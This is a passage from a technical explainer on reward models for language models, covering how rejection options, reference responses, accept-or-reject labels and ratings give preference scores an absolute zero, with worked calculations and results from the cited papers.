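The 1 in the denominator is the outside option's term. Its normalized reward is $C(x) - C(x) = 0$, and $e^0 = 1$. Adding a constant to the rewards of all the responses now changes the probabilities, because the 1 stays fixed while the other terms change. If all the rewards rise, annotators reject less often.

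Adding 5 to the value of every response and to $C(x)$ still leaves every $R$ unchanged. The choices therefore show only how far each response's value lies above or below $C(x)$, not $C(x)$ itself. Rho and Lee's network outputs $R$ directly instead of estimating $C(x)$ separately, so it has to learn from the text of the prompt how strict annotators tend to be.

Rho and Lee describe the normalized reward as "fully identified", which is true once we assume the size of the noise. The outside option fixes the location of the scores but not their unit. Whether a response counts as acceptable depends only on the location.

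### Recovering rewards from observed choices

Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels when we divide one by the other. Taking the logarithm gives

$$R_i = \log P(y_i) - \log P(\text{reject all}).$$

This is the same formula as for cereal brands, with the share of shoppers who buy nothing replaced by the share of annotators who reject everything. Economists often have to estimate how many people considered buying and did not, because sales records omit them, but researchers collecting annotations can count every rejection.

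Suppose that 100 annotators see the same two responses. Fifty pick the first, 30 pick the second and 20 reject both. Then

$$R_1 = \log\frac{0.50}{0.20} = \log 2.5 = 0.92, \qquad R_2 = \log\frac{0.30}{0.20} = \log 1.5 = 0.41.$$

Putting these rewards back into the model gives the observed shares. The denominator is $1 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 5$, so the shares are $2.5/5 = 50\%$, $1.5/5 = 30\%$ and $1/5 = 20\%$.

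A Bradley-Terry model would use only the 80 annotators who picked a response. Of these, 62.5% picked the first, so the gap between the scores is $\log(0.625/0.375) = 0.51$, the same as the gap between the normalized rewards. Subtracting $C(x)$ from the score of every response to a prompt does not change their order or the distances between them, so the new model works just as well for a developer who only wants a ranking.

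On another prompt, 10 annotators out of 100 pick the first response, 6 pick the second and 84 reject both. The first response again gets 62.5% of the picks, and the Bradley-Terry gap is again 0.51. But the normalized rewards are now −2.13 and −2.64. The two prompts look alike in the pairwise data, although annotators mostly accepted the responses to the earlier prompt and mostly rejected the responses to this one.

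Rho and Lee call a response acceptable if its normalized reward is above zero, which means that more annotators pick it than reject every response. The second response in the first example is acceptable because 30% of annotators picked it and 20% rejected every response. Although 70% did not pick it, many of those who preferred the first response may have found the second acceptable too.

The sign of the reward depends less on the Gumbel assumption than its size does. Under any noise that is independent and identically distributed across options, people choose higher-value options more often than lower-value ones. A response chosen more often than rejection therefore has a value above the bar.

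The shares are uncertain when they come from a limited number of annotators. If $n_i$ annotators pick a response and $n_0$ reject every response, the standard error of $R_i$ is about $\sqrt{1/n_i + 1/n_0}$. For the first response in the example this is 0.26, which gives a 95% interval from 0.40 to 1.43. The interval for the second is −0.16 to 0.97, so 100 annotators are too few to tell whether it is acceptable. No one collects close to 100 judgements on every response, so, as with pairwise data, a network has to learn from many prompts which features of a response lead annotators to accept or reject it.

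### Independence of irrelevant alternatives as an assumption

An annotator who picks the first response prefers it to the second response and to rejecting both. The choice does not show whether the annotator would have accepted the second response on its own. Of the 100 annotators in the example, 30 accepted the second response by picking it and 20 turned it down by rejecting both. The other 50 picked the first response, so we don't know whether they found the second acceptable.

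The model infers the missing verdicts by assuming the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The odds of picking the second response rather than rejecting both are 30 to 20, and the model assumes they stay the same if the first response is removed. It therefore predicts that 60 out of 100 annotators would accept the second response if they saw it alone. Thirty of these are the annotators who picked it. The other 30 are inferred from the assumption, which implies that 60% of the 50 annotators who picked the first response would also have accepted the second.

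Rho and Lee say their model has this property and call it "a tolerable approximation" for responses to a fixed prompt with an outside option. They add that correlated responses would need a more complex noise model. The standard objection, which Gerard Debreu raised against Luce in 1960, is that the odds change when two options are near-copies of each other.

Developers can test the assumption with a method that, according to the Nobel Prize account, Jerry Hausman and McFadden devised in 1984. It compares estimates from the full set of options with estimates from a subset. If the assumption holds, the two sets of estimates should not differ systematically. In the example, developers would show only the first response to a new group of annotators. The model predicts that $2.5/3.5$, or 71%, will accept it. A much lower figure would suggest that the weak second response had made the first look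 better than it was.

The same assumption determines how the number of responses affects the rejection rate. If every response to a prompt has a normalized reward of −1, annotators who see one response will reject it 73% of the time. They will reject both of two responses 58% of the time, and all of ten responses only 21% of the time, because each additional response is another chance for the noise to make a response seem acceptable. A team that tracked only the rejection rate could therefore seem to improve its policy by showing annotators more responses. The rewards correct for this, provided that each response has its own noise.

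There is little evidence so far on how well the model fits human annotators. Rho and Lee tested it on film reviews with simulated annotators. They generated the annotators' choices by adding independent Gumbel noise to a sentiment classifier's scores, so their data satisfied the model's assumption by construction.

### How rejections move the scores in training

Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If annotation $k$ offers $J_k$ responses to prompt $x_k$, and the annotator picks response $y_{k,d}$, its contribution to the log-likelihood is

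$$R(x_k, y_{k,d}) - \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J_k} e^{R(x_k,y_{k,j})}\Big).$$

If the annotator rejects every response, the first term is zero. In training, Rho and Lee maximise the sum of these contributions over all annotations. The number of responses can vary between annotations, and a single response is enough.

A training step on a pairwise comparison raises one score by as much as it lowers the other, so it leaves their midpoint where it was. The outside option removes this balance. If $L$ is the loss for one annotation, the negative of its log-likelihood, its slope with respect to the reward of response $i$ is

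$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial R_i} = P(y_i) - d_i,$$

with $d_i$ equal to 1 if the annotator picked response $i$ and 0 otherwise. Take the rewards of 0.92 and 0.41, for which the model predicts 50%, 30% and 20%. When an annotator picks the first response, a training step raises its reward in proportion to 0.5 and lowers the other in proportion to 0.3. The sum of the two rewards goes up by 0.2. When an annotator rejects both, the step lowers the first by 0.5 and the second by 0.3, so the sum goes down by 0.8.

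Over many annotations, these movements balance only when the rewards are at the right level. Suppose 80% of annotators pick a response, 20% reject both, and the model predicts these rates. The average upward push on the sum of the two rewards is then $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, and the average downward push is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. If both rewards were a point too high, the model would predict too few rejections, and the actual rejections would pull both rewards down.

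### Bradley-Terry with one more competitor

With a single response on offer, the model becomes

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{e^{R}}{1+e^{R}} = \sigma(R), \qquad P(\text{reject}) = \sigma(-R).$$

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. A reward of 0 means a 50% chance of acceptance and a reward of 2 means an 88% chance, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry score can't be converted into a probability of acceptance.

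The formula $\sigma(R)$ is also the Bradley-Terry formula $\sigma(R - 0)$ for a contest between the response and an opponent with a score of zero. With several responses, annotators who pick either $y_1$ or $y_2$ still pick $y_1$ with probability $\sigma(R_1 - R_2)$. The multinomial logit with an outside option is therefore a Bradley-Terry model with one extra competitor, which takes part in every contest and always has a score of zero. That score represents different standards on different prompts, such as a strict one for a question about the dose of a medicine and a lenient one for a request for a limerick.

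A developer could exploit this with existing code by recording a pick of $y_1$ as two wins, over $y_2$ and the extra competitor, and a rejection as a win for the extra competitor over each response. Given enough data and a free score for each response, this gives the same rewards, because the multinomial logit and the pairwise formula imply the same odds. But unlike the log-likelihood above, it counts each judgement as two independent pieces of evidence, so it overstates how precise the rewards are.

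Without an outside option, offering annotators more responses does not reveal absolute quality. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, train policies on choices of the best response, or the best few, from a larger set. One of their two main versions uses the multinomial logit without an outside option. The denominator then contains only the responses, so adding a constant to all their rewards cancels as before, and Tang and Feng require the data to determine the rewards only up to such a shift and a change of scale. Picking the best of ten responses gives more information about the gaps between rewards than picking the better of two, but no information about whether the best response is good.

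Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. In the earlier dataset of 10,000 prompts with two responses each, pairwise comparisons left one level per prompt undetermined. With the outside option, each prompt has three shares that must add up to 100%, so two are free, which gives 20,000 numbers for 20,000 rewards.

The two models compare as follows.

| | Bradley-Terry | Multinomial logit with an outside option |
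|---|---|---|
| Data needed | The preferred response in each pair | The preferred response among one or more, or a rejection of all |
| What the data determine | Gaps between responses to the same prompt | The same gaps, and the distance of each response from the bar for its prompt |
| What stays undetermined | One level per prompt, and the unit | The height of the bar, and the unit |
| Assumptions | Independent noise of equal size on both responses | The same for every response, and also for the bar |
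| What breaks | With cyclical preferences, the gaps depend on which responses the developer sampled | The same problem, and near-identical responses, an altered share of rejections or rejections unrelated to quality can move the zero |

The second model depends on annotators sometimes rejecting every response. If the policy is so good that they almost never do, Rho and Lee consider an ordinary Bradley-Terry model sufficient for ranking its responses. For example, if two responses have normalized rewards of 5 and 4, the denominator is $1 + 148.4 + 54.6$, and the 1 adds little. The model predicts that annotators pick the first response 72.7% of the time, against 73.1% in the Bradley-Terry model, and reject both 0.5% of the time.

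In 1,000 annotations of that pair, we would expect about five rejections. With so few, the reward of 5 has a standard error of about 0.45. The reward is still almost certainly positive, so the level is least precise where an accept-or-reject decision depends on it least. A developer who skips the outside option for this reason is assuming that the policy will stay good, even on prompts unlike those in the data.

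At the other extreme, when most annotators reject both responses, few comparisons remain. If the normalized rewards are −4 and −5, about 975 of 1,000 annotators reject both, and only 25 pick a response. The estimated gap between the two rewards then has a standard error of 0.45, compared with 0.07 if all 1,000 annotators had to choose. An annotation scheme could avoid this loss of precision by asking separately which response is better and whether either is acceptable.

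Rho and Lee instead take frequent rejections as a sign that the policy needs work, such as another round of training on good examples. They advise against resampling the data to even out the proportions, because that shifts the rewards.

### The rejection label in HelpSteer2-Preference

Nvidia's researchers collected rejections of this kind before Rho and Lee proposed their model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe how annotators compared two responses to each prompt. They could choose among six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or a seventh option, "Neither response is valid", which had the code −100. The scheme did not allow ties, because the team wanted annotators to look closely at small differences. (The grade of 0 in the resulting data comes from averaging annotators who disagreed.)

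The guidelines illustrate the seventh option with a question about what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco. One response answers 8 p.m. and the other 10 p.m., but the correct answer is 4 or 5 a.m. the next day, depending on daylight saving time. If annotators had been forced to choose between the two, they would have marked a wrong answer as the winner.

Nvidia's team asked three to five annotators to judge each pair and then excluded every judgement of −100. After exclusions and skipped tasks, fewer than 10% of the pairs had fewer than three usable judgements. The team also removed pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or showed no preference on average, leaving 7,118. Rho and Lee cite the −100 label, which the team used only to clean the data, as a precursor of their outside option.

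If the independence assumption holds, discarding rejections does not distort the gaps between responses. As the Nobel Prize account explains, the parameters for two options can be estimated using only the people who chose one of them. In the earlier examples, deleting the 20 rejections from the first prompt leaves 50 picks against 30, and deleting the 84 from the second leaves 10 against 6. The gap is still 0.51 in both cases, so the exclusion was reasonable for training a Bradley-Terry model.

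The deletions remove information about the level of the scores, so the acceptable pair and the unacceptable pair then differ only in how many votes they have. A pair that every annotator rejects, as the guidelines recommend for the two answers about Singapore, drops out of the data, so the reward model never trains on some of the clearest cases of two bad responses. If only some annotators reject both responses, the pair stays in the data without those rejections. For example, if two out of four annotators prefer the first response and two reject both, the remaining data show a unanimous preference for the first.

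The dataset does keep some absolute information, since the annotators also rated each response separately for helpfulness and other qualities. If the −100 labels had been included in a model with an outside option, a reward above zero would have meant only that a response was not egregiously bad, which is less than most users would expect of an acceptable answer. Under the guidelines, annotators use the label only for "egregious issues" and state a preference even when the better response is misleading or ignores some of the instructions, as long as the other is plainly worse.

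## Other ways to fix the zero: reference responses, accept-or-reject labels and ratings

Few datasets record rejections. A developer who has only pairwise comparisons can still give the scores a zero by choosing a reference response for each prompt and subtracting its score from all the others. The level of quality that zero represents depends on how good the reference is. Other developers instead ask annotators to accept or reject a single response, or to rate it on a fixed scale.

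### Scoring against a reference response

In their work on transforming and combining rewards, Wang and colleagues begin with what training should achieve. Suppose that people could call each response good or not good, and let $p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$ be the chance that they call response $y$ good. One way to get good responses is to draw them from the starting policy $\pi_0$ and keep each one with that probability. By Bayes' rule, the responses that survive follow the distribution $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$, rescaled to add up to 1. Wang and colleagues want the trained policy to produce this distribution directly, with a number $\gamma$ to control how strongly it favours good responses:

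$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\; p(\text{good}\mid x,y)^{1/\gamma}.$$

With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, training on a utility $u$ ideally reweights that policy by $e^{u(x,y)/\gamma}$. This matches the target when $u(x,y) = \log p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$, so training should maximise the log probability that the response is good.

Pairwise comparisons do not supply this chance until someone defines "good". Wang and colleagues call a response good if an annotator would prefer it to the reference response. Writing $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for the reference's score, the Bradley-Terry model gives the chance as $\sigma(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x))$, and therefore

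$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

They call this the log-sigmoid-centered transformation. Adding $C(x)$ to every score for the prompt shifts $r$ and $r_{\text{ref}}$ equally, so the unknown level cancels in their difference. The reference acts like the extra zero-score competitor in the outside-option model, except that the developer picks it and the annotators never see it as a standard.

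The transformation reduces the reward for improving a response that is already good. Suppose one response would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores are $\log(0.99/0.01) = 4.60$ and $\log(0.999/0.001) = 6.91$ above the reference's. With $\gamma = 1$, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by $e^{6.91-4.60}$, or about 10. Training on the transformed scores multiplies them by $0.999/0.99$, or about 1.01. If the reference is a decent answer, people would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably detect it either.

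The transformation changes almost nothing far below the reference. If one response beats the reference 0.1% of the time and another beats it 1% of the time, both the raw and the transformed scores favour the better one by a factor of about 10. Training therefore concentrates on responses that fall short of the reference.

### A refusal and a percentile as references

Wang and colleagues used two kinds of reference. For harmlessness, they used variations on the sentence "I can't answer that", since a refusal is harmless enough on almost any prompt. For helpfulness, a refusal would be far too low a standard, so they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting policy, scored them, and used the 85th percentile of the scores. To estimate this level on other prompts, they trained two models to predict the average and standard deviation of the scores and assumed that the scores follow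 a normal distribution, which puts the 85th percentile about 1.04 standard deviations above the average.

The experiments used Anthropic's datasets of 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, with half of each for training a reward model and half for training the policy. Both models were small versions of Google's models, and the reward model had 220 million parameters. Two other models judged the results. A larger reward model, trained on the same comparisons, checked whether each response beat the 85th percentile of the starting policy's responses for helpfulness or the 95th for harmlessness. PaLM 2, a general language model, compared each response with one from the starting policy.

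Under both judges, the policy trained on transformed scores won more often than the policy trained on raw scores, at every distance from the starting policy. It produced fewer responses with very low or extremely high scores. It also less often formatted answers as lists or told users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional, both of which the reward models scored too highly. These gains are relative to the starting policy, so they support the transformation as a training method but don't show that the responses scored above zero were good.

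In another helpfulness experiment, Wang and colleagues applied the log-sigmoid to raw scores without subtracting a reference, which treats a raw score of 0 as the bar on every prompt. The trained policy was worse than one trained on untransformed scores. They explain this partly by the fact that a fixed zero has no meaning in a Bradley-Terry model, and partly by the height of the bar, since a very low bar stops training too early and a very high one makes the transformation useless. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but in either case the level that the network happened to learn was a poor substitute for a chosen one. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid had no effect, as expected, because the shift cancels in training.

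The reference also allows rewards to be combined so that a response must be good in every respect to score well. Suppose response A beats the references 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while response B beats them 45% and 99% of the time. The raw scores relative to the references add up to 4.39 for both responses. Adding the transformed scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which puts A ahead, with $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ against $0.45 \times 0.99 = 0.45$ for B. Multiplying is right only if the two judgements are independent given the prompt and response, which Wang and colleagues assume.

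In their tests with both the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, a response counted as a success if it beat the starting policy's median on each. The sum of transformed scores did better than weighted sums of raw scores, both in training and when choosing the best of up to 191 responses.

### How the percentile moves

The two references give the zero different meanings. A refusal is a fixed text whose harmlessness anyone can check, so a positive harmlessness score means that annotators would probably consider the response safer than a refusal. The 85th percentile is relative to the starting policy, so about 15% of that policy's responses score above zero on every prompt, even prompts that are far too hard for it.

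In the earlier news summary example, if the starting policy almost always summarises articles well, most of its good summaries score below zero. In the theorem example, if the policy has never produced a correct proof, about 15% of its wrong proofs score above zero.

The bar also moves when the policy changes, as does a zero set at the policy's average score. If a team adopts an improved policy as its new starting point, a response that used to be above the bar may fall below it.

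A bar slightly above the policy's usual performance is useful for training because it leaves room for improvement. Wang and colleagues treat the reference as a setting to tune. When they combined helpfulness with harmlessness, they lowered the helpfulness bar to the 75th percentile for training and to the median for best-of-N sampling. A product team that needs the same standard next year would have to fix the reference texts in advance and have people check that each is just barely acceptable. That takes one verified response per prompt, which is practical for a test set but not for the unlimited prompts of a live service.

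Another problem is that any error in the reference's score shifts the zero for every response to the prompt. If the reward model scores a reference refusal one point too high, a response that annotators would prefer to the refusal 62% of the time gets a normalized score of −0.5 and fails.

### Accept-or-reject labels

No reference is needed if annotators accept or reject each response on its own. Many chat services already collect such labels through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The standard way to fit them is logistic regression, which is also what the outside option reduces to when an annotator sees a single response. A score of $r$ predicts acceptance with probability $\sigma(r)$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(r)$ for an accepted response and $-\log\sigma(-r)$ for a rejected one. With enough data, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so the labels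 determine the level of the scores. If annotators accept a response 80% of the time, its score is $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. Adding 1 to that score would predict 92% acceptance and fit the labels worse. Wang and colleagues include this case as a warm-up to their derivation, with utility $\log\sigma(r)$ and no reference to subtract.

Accept-or-reject labels give less information about the order of responses than comparisons do. If two responses get one label each and both are accepted, the labels don't show which is better, while a single comparison would give some evidence. A developer who wants both an absolute quality level and a precise ranking needs many labels per response or a second kind of judgement.

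Two well-known methods use accept-or-reject labels to train a policy without a separate reward model, and both put the zero somewhere else. Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, in 2024. It takes DPO's implicit reward, $\hat r$, and measures it from a reference point $z_0$. Apart from weights that the developer sets for the two labels, training tries to increase

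$$\sigma(\hat r - z_0)\ \text{for desirable responses}, \qquad \sigma(z_0 - \hat r)\ \text{for undesirable ones}.$$

The reference point is $z_0 = \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, the average implicit reward of the current policy's responses. The implicit reward measures how much training has raised a response's probability, so zero stands for the policy's average on that measure.

Calculating this average exactly would require fresh samples at every step, so KTO estimates it from the training batch. It pairs each prompt with a response from another prompt in the batch, averages the implicit rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. Every example in the batch shares the resulting reference point. This point determines where the curve flattens, and it changes as the policy moves away from $\pi_0$.

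KTO can learn from the labels without recovering the absolute quality level they indicate. Suppose annotators label every response to one prompt desirable and every response to another undesirable. A logistic reward model trained on these labels would give high scores on the first prompt and low scores on the second. KTO's implicit rewards, like DPO's, average zero or less over the starting policy's responses to each prompt.

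### Binary classifier optimization

Jung and colleagues' binary classifier optimization, also from 2024, applies the logistic loss to the same implicit reward after subtracting a shift $\delta$. The purpose of the shift is clearest for one desirable response with reward $a$ and one undesirable response with reward $b$. The logistic losses of the two add up to the logarithm of

$$\big(1+e^{-(a-\delta)}\big)\big(1+e^{\,b-\delta}\big) = 1 + e^{-(a-b)} + e^{-(a-\delta)} + e^{\,b-\delta}.$$

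The first two terms on the right are the ones inside the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry loss, since $-\log\sigma(a-b) = \log(1+e^{-(a-b)})$. The other two are positive, so the combined logistic loss is always larger than the pairwise loss, and reducing it lowers an upper bound on the pairwise loss. This explains how a method trained without comparisons can still learn to rank.

The limit is tightest when the sum of the two extra terms is smallest. Their product is $e^{-(a-b)}$ for any shift, so the sum is smallest when the terms are equal, at $\delta = (a+b)/2$. Over a whole dataset, Jung and colleagues use the midpoint between the average rewards of the desirable and undesirable responses, and update it from the training batches. If the averages are 1.2 and −0.4, the zero lies at 0.4.

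Tying the zero to this midpoint discards much of the absolute information in the labels. If the implicit rewards of all the labelled responses rose by 5, the midpoint would also rise by 5 and the loss would stay the same. The midpoint also weights the two averages equally. If they are 1.2 and −0.4, the midpoint is 0.4 whether a policy's users approve of nine responses in ten or one in ten, but in ordinary logistic regression the scores would have to predict these different approval rates.

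### Treating the winner of a pair as desirable

Since pairwise datasets are plentiful, developers often convert them for these methods by labelling the winner of each pair desirable and the loser undesirable. The labels are still relative, though they look absolute, because each pair yields one of each however good or bad its responses are. One of two excellent summaries is labelled undesirable, and one of the two wrong answers about the time in Singapore is labelled desirable. If the policy gives acceptable answers 95% of the time on one prompt and 5% on another, exactly half of the converted labels for each prompt are still "desirable".

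A logistic model fitted to converted labels puts zero halfway between the two responses on each prompt, just as centering does. In the earlier example, 73% of annotators preferred the better summary, so it gets the label "desirable" 73% of the time and scores $\log(0.73/0.27) = 1$. The other summary gets that label 27% of the time and scores −1. The two proofs have the same 73% split, so they also score 1 and −1. The gap of 2 between the responses in each pair is double the Bradley-Terry gap.

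With more than two responses per prompt, the logistic score reflects how often a response beats the other sampled responses. A response that wins half its comparisons scores zero. Converting comparisons into labels is reasonable for a team that only wants to improve its policy, because the argument about the two losses still holds and the policy still learns to favour winners. But developers can't use the scores to decide which responses to accept or reject, even though the training labels are "desirable" and "undesirable".

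### Ratings on a fixed scale

Ratings give an absolute level because the scale describes each point in words. In HelpSteer2, annotators rate helpfulness from 0 to 4, where 0 means not helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 4 perfectly helpful. A regression reward model learns to predict these ratings by minimizing squared error. If its errors average zero, adding a constant $c$ to every score raises the average squared error by $c^2$, whereas the same shift does not change the Bradley-Terry loss. A developer who considers "mostly helpful" acceptable can subtract 3 from each score and use zero as the threshold.

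The level is only as reliable as the annotators' interpretation of the words. Suppose a strict annotator rates every response half a point lower than the average annotator does. The half point cancels when that person compares two responses, but it remains in a single rating. Averaging ratings from several annotators reduces this error, but it doesn't reduce a shift in standards that they all share, such as users' rising expectations of chatbots over time.

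Ratings are also too coarse to capture some preferences. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia had annotators both rate and compare the same responses. The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated strongly with the preference between them, at 0.90, but annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings.

The Nvidia team also used this dataset to test whether a reward model trained on ratings ranks responses worse than one trained on comparisons. Earlier reward models of the two kinds had learned from different prompts and responses, so nobody could tell whether differences in their performance came from the type of judgement or the data. Comparisons converted from ratings had worked poorly in the team's early experiments, so it used ratings and comparisons that had been collected separately. It trained every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct,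 a language model with 70 billion parameters. The team tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks that each require the reward model to score the better of two responses higher.

| Training data and method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness and four other qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
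| Comparisons, loss with a margin for stronger preferences | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, loss multiplied by preference strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then comparisons with multiplied loss | 93.7 |

On RewardBench, the best model trained on ratings and the best trained only on comparisons differ by 0.3 points, too little to show that either is better. For a model that gets 93% of about 3,000 tasks right, the random selection of tasks alone makes the score uncertain by roughly half a point. Training on ratings thus provided an absolute level without visibly worsening the ranking, at least with Nvidia's carefully filtered data. RewardBench does not test that level, because adding 10 points to a model's score for every response would not change its result.

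Training on ratings and then on comparisons gave the highest RewardBench result, 94.1, but the final model's scores no longer followed the rating scale. Nvidia started with the rating model, whose scores usually stayed between 0 and 4, trained it further on comparisons and then extrapolated the change in its weights. The resulting model scored the benchmark's responses from −33.50 to 2.65, so the old cut-off of 3 would have rejected all of them. The extrapolation may have widened the range, but nothing in the comparison loss would have kept the scores on the original scale.

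For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend using rating models to select training examples by a fixed cut-off. They recommend Bradley-Terry models only for relative selection, such as keeping the best of ten responses to a prompt.

### Learning a distribution of ratings

A predicted average rating doesn't show whether annotators disagree. An average of 5 on a scale from 1 to 9 may mean that everyone finds a response mediocre, or that half of the annotators love it and half hate it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces a model that predicts a probability for each rating instead. The method prompts a language model for a score and reads the probability it assigns to each of the nine digits as the next token. The final score is the average of the digits, weighted by these probabilities.

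The model can learn from ordinary comparisons. If $p_1(s)$ and $p_2(s)$ are the probabilities that responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ have rating $s$, the first wins when its rating is higher:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_1(s) \sum_{t=1}^{s-1} p_2(t).$$

This is again a random utility model, with a bounded set of ratings in place of Gumbel noise. Comparisons still can't fix the level, because ratings of 9 and 8 give the first response a 100% chance of winning, and so do ratings of 2 and 1. Any information about absolute quality in the trained model's ratings comes from what the language model already associated with low and high marks, and from patterns across the training pairs.

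A second stage therefore adds labels of absolute quality. Each response in a labelled pair is marked bad (a rating of 1–3), normal (4–6) or good (7–9). Training rewards the model for putting its probability in the right range as well as for ranking the pair correctly. In a pair of two good responses, the winner can move towards 9 while the loser stays at 7 or above. In a pair of two bad ones, even the winner should not exceed 3, whereas calling every winner desirable would treat it the same as a good response.

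When the responses in a pair have different labels, restricting each rating to its label's range would remove any incentive to separate them further, since a 7 would count as much as a 9. Region flooding tuning widens the set of rating combinations that count, so that moving the winner up and the loser down still helps. The method can also use pairs that have only a preference, so a team doesn't have to label every pair.

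The developers trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on 130,000 pairs and compared them on four benchmarks. On the same 32-billion-parameter language model, the ordinal loss gave accuracy 1.1 to 2.1 points higher than an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Adding the quality labels raised the 32-billion-parameter model's ranking score from 66.1 to 67.3 on a benchmark of verifiably correct answers, but lowered it from 91.3 to 88.9 on RewardBench. The developers suspect errors in the labels, which an AI system assigned roughly and people corrected only lightly.

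The labels improved estimates of absolute quality more. The developers tested this on RewardBench responses sorted into the three quality ranges. The expected calibration error, which is the average difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right, was 26.7% for the untrained language model, 10.6% after training on comparisons and 5.2% after adding the labels. Accuracy on the same test rose from 70% to 81% and then 91%.

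In another test, experts picked 100 clearly good responses and 100 clearly bad ones. The model trained only on comparisons mostly scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5. Adding the labels moved scores for the good responses to between 7 and 9 and scores for the bad ones to between 1 and 3. This is some of the most direct evidence that a reward model can learn an absolute level, but the test left out borderline responses, where the position of a threshold matters most.

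A role-playing test illustrates why a level is needed even with a good ranking. The developers collected 5 to 10 responses to each of 500 questions and checked the quality label of the response that each reward model scored highest. For the best model, trained with quality labels on role-playing and general data, the top response was good for 55.8% of the questions, normal for 3.5% and bad for 40.7%. Some of the questions with a bad top response may have had no better one, since roughly 69% of all the responses were bad.

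### Bundles

Choices can also reveal a zero without asking people what is acceptable, if they compare combinations of items and the value of a combination is the sum of its items' values. Thurstone and Jones used this idea in 1957 to measure the value of gifts. Suppose comparisons give a pen a score of 3, a lamp a score of 4 and the two together a score of 5, each shifted by the same unknown amount $c$. The separate scores add up to 7 and include the shift twice, while the combined score includes it once. The difference, $7 - 5 = 2$, is therefore $c$, and the true values are 1 for the pen, 2 for the lamp and 3 for both. Zero then means a gift that adds nothing. The method suits gifts because someone who owns a pen can still use a lamp. Two responses to the same prompt are alternatives, so a second correct answer adds little to the first, and one that contradicts the first may make the pair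 worse than either alone.

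## What a score of zero means, and what it does not

With an outside option, a score of zero means that annotators are as likely to reject a response as to accept it. Readers can still overinterpret that zero even if the multinomial logit describes the annotators exactly, which we assume for now.

### One response or several

A response with a normalized reward of $R = 0$ has a 50% chance of acceptance only when annotators see it alone. If $n$ responses all have a reward of zero, each adds 1 to the denominator, and so does the outside option. Therefore

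$$P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Annotators reject everything 25% of the time when they see three such responses and 10% when they see nine.

One can convert a rejection rate into a reward only by taking the number of responses into account. If $n$ responses share the same reward and annotators reject them all with frequency $q$, that reward is

$$R = \log\frac{1-q}{n\,q}.$$

Suppose three teams each report that annotators rejected every response shown 20% of the time. The first team showed one response per prompt, so its reward is 1.39. The second showed four, which gives a reward of 0, and the third showed ten, which gives −0.92. Annotators would accept the three teams' responses 80%, 50% and 29% of the time if they saw each response alone.

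A simple relabeling corrects for the number of responses shown. When Rho and Lee test their reward model, they turn each choice into yes-or-no labels. If an annotator picks a response, it gets an "acceptable" label and the others get none. If the annotator rejects them all, each gets an "unacceptable" label. A response with reward $R$ then gets acceptable and unacceptable labels in the ratio $e^{R}$ to 1, however many others appear beside it. With nine responses at zero, annotators pick one 90% of the time, but each rejection produces nine unacceptable labels, so the two kinds of label are equally common. Teams that show different numbers of responses can therefore compare their shares of acceptable labels, provided that the independence of irrelevant alternatives holds.

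### Why zero survives a change of unit

The outside option leaves the unit of the scores open, because the size of the annotators' noise is an assumption. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, make the unit explicit with a number $\beta$, which is larger when people choose more consistently. Applied to a contest between a response and rejection, their formula gives the response's distance from the bar as

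$$V(x,y) - C(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the chance of acceptance. If annotators accept a response 73% of the time, it lies 1 above the bar when $\beta = 1$ but only 0.5 above it when $\beta = 2$. If they accept it half the time, the logarithm is zero and $\beta$ makes no difference. Heights work the same way, since sea level is zero in both metres and feet but a height of 1 is not the same in both.

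Annotators are probably more consistent on some prompts than on others. For example, their judgments may be much less noisy for arithmetic answers than for poems. A fitted score of 1 then means 73% acceptance for both, but the poem's quality must be further above its bar to earn that score. A score of zero means the response is exactly at its bar in both cases, however noisy the judgments are.

### Preferred to rejection, on this prompt

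A positive score means that these annotators are more likely to accept the response than reject it, but they may be wrong to accept it. For example, if they can't check a confident answer about whether two medicines are safe together, they may accept it 90% of the time even if it is wrong. Its score of 2.2 would still be a correct estimate of their behaviour.

The score also depends on what the annotators want. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that some annotators value detailed explanations, some favour strict refusals on safety grounds, and others prefer a helpful redirection. A flat refusal could therefore score above zero with one pool of annotators and below zero with another, even if neither pool made a mistake.

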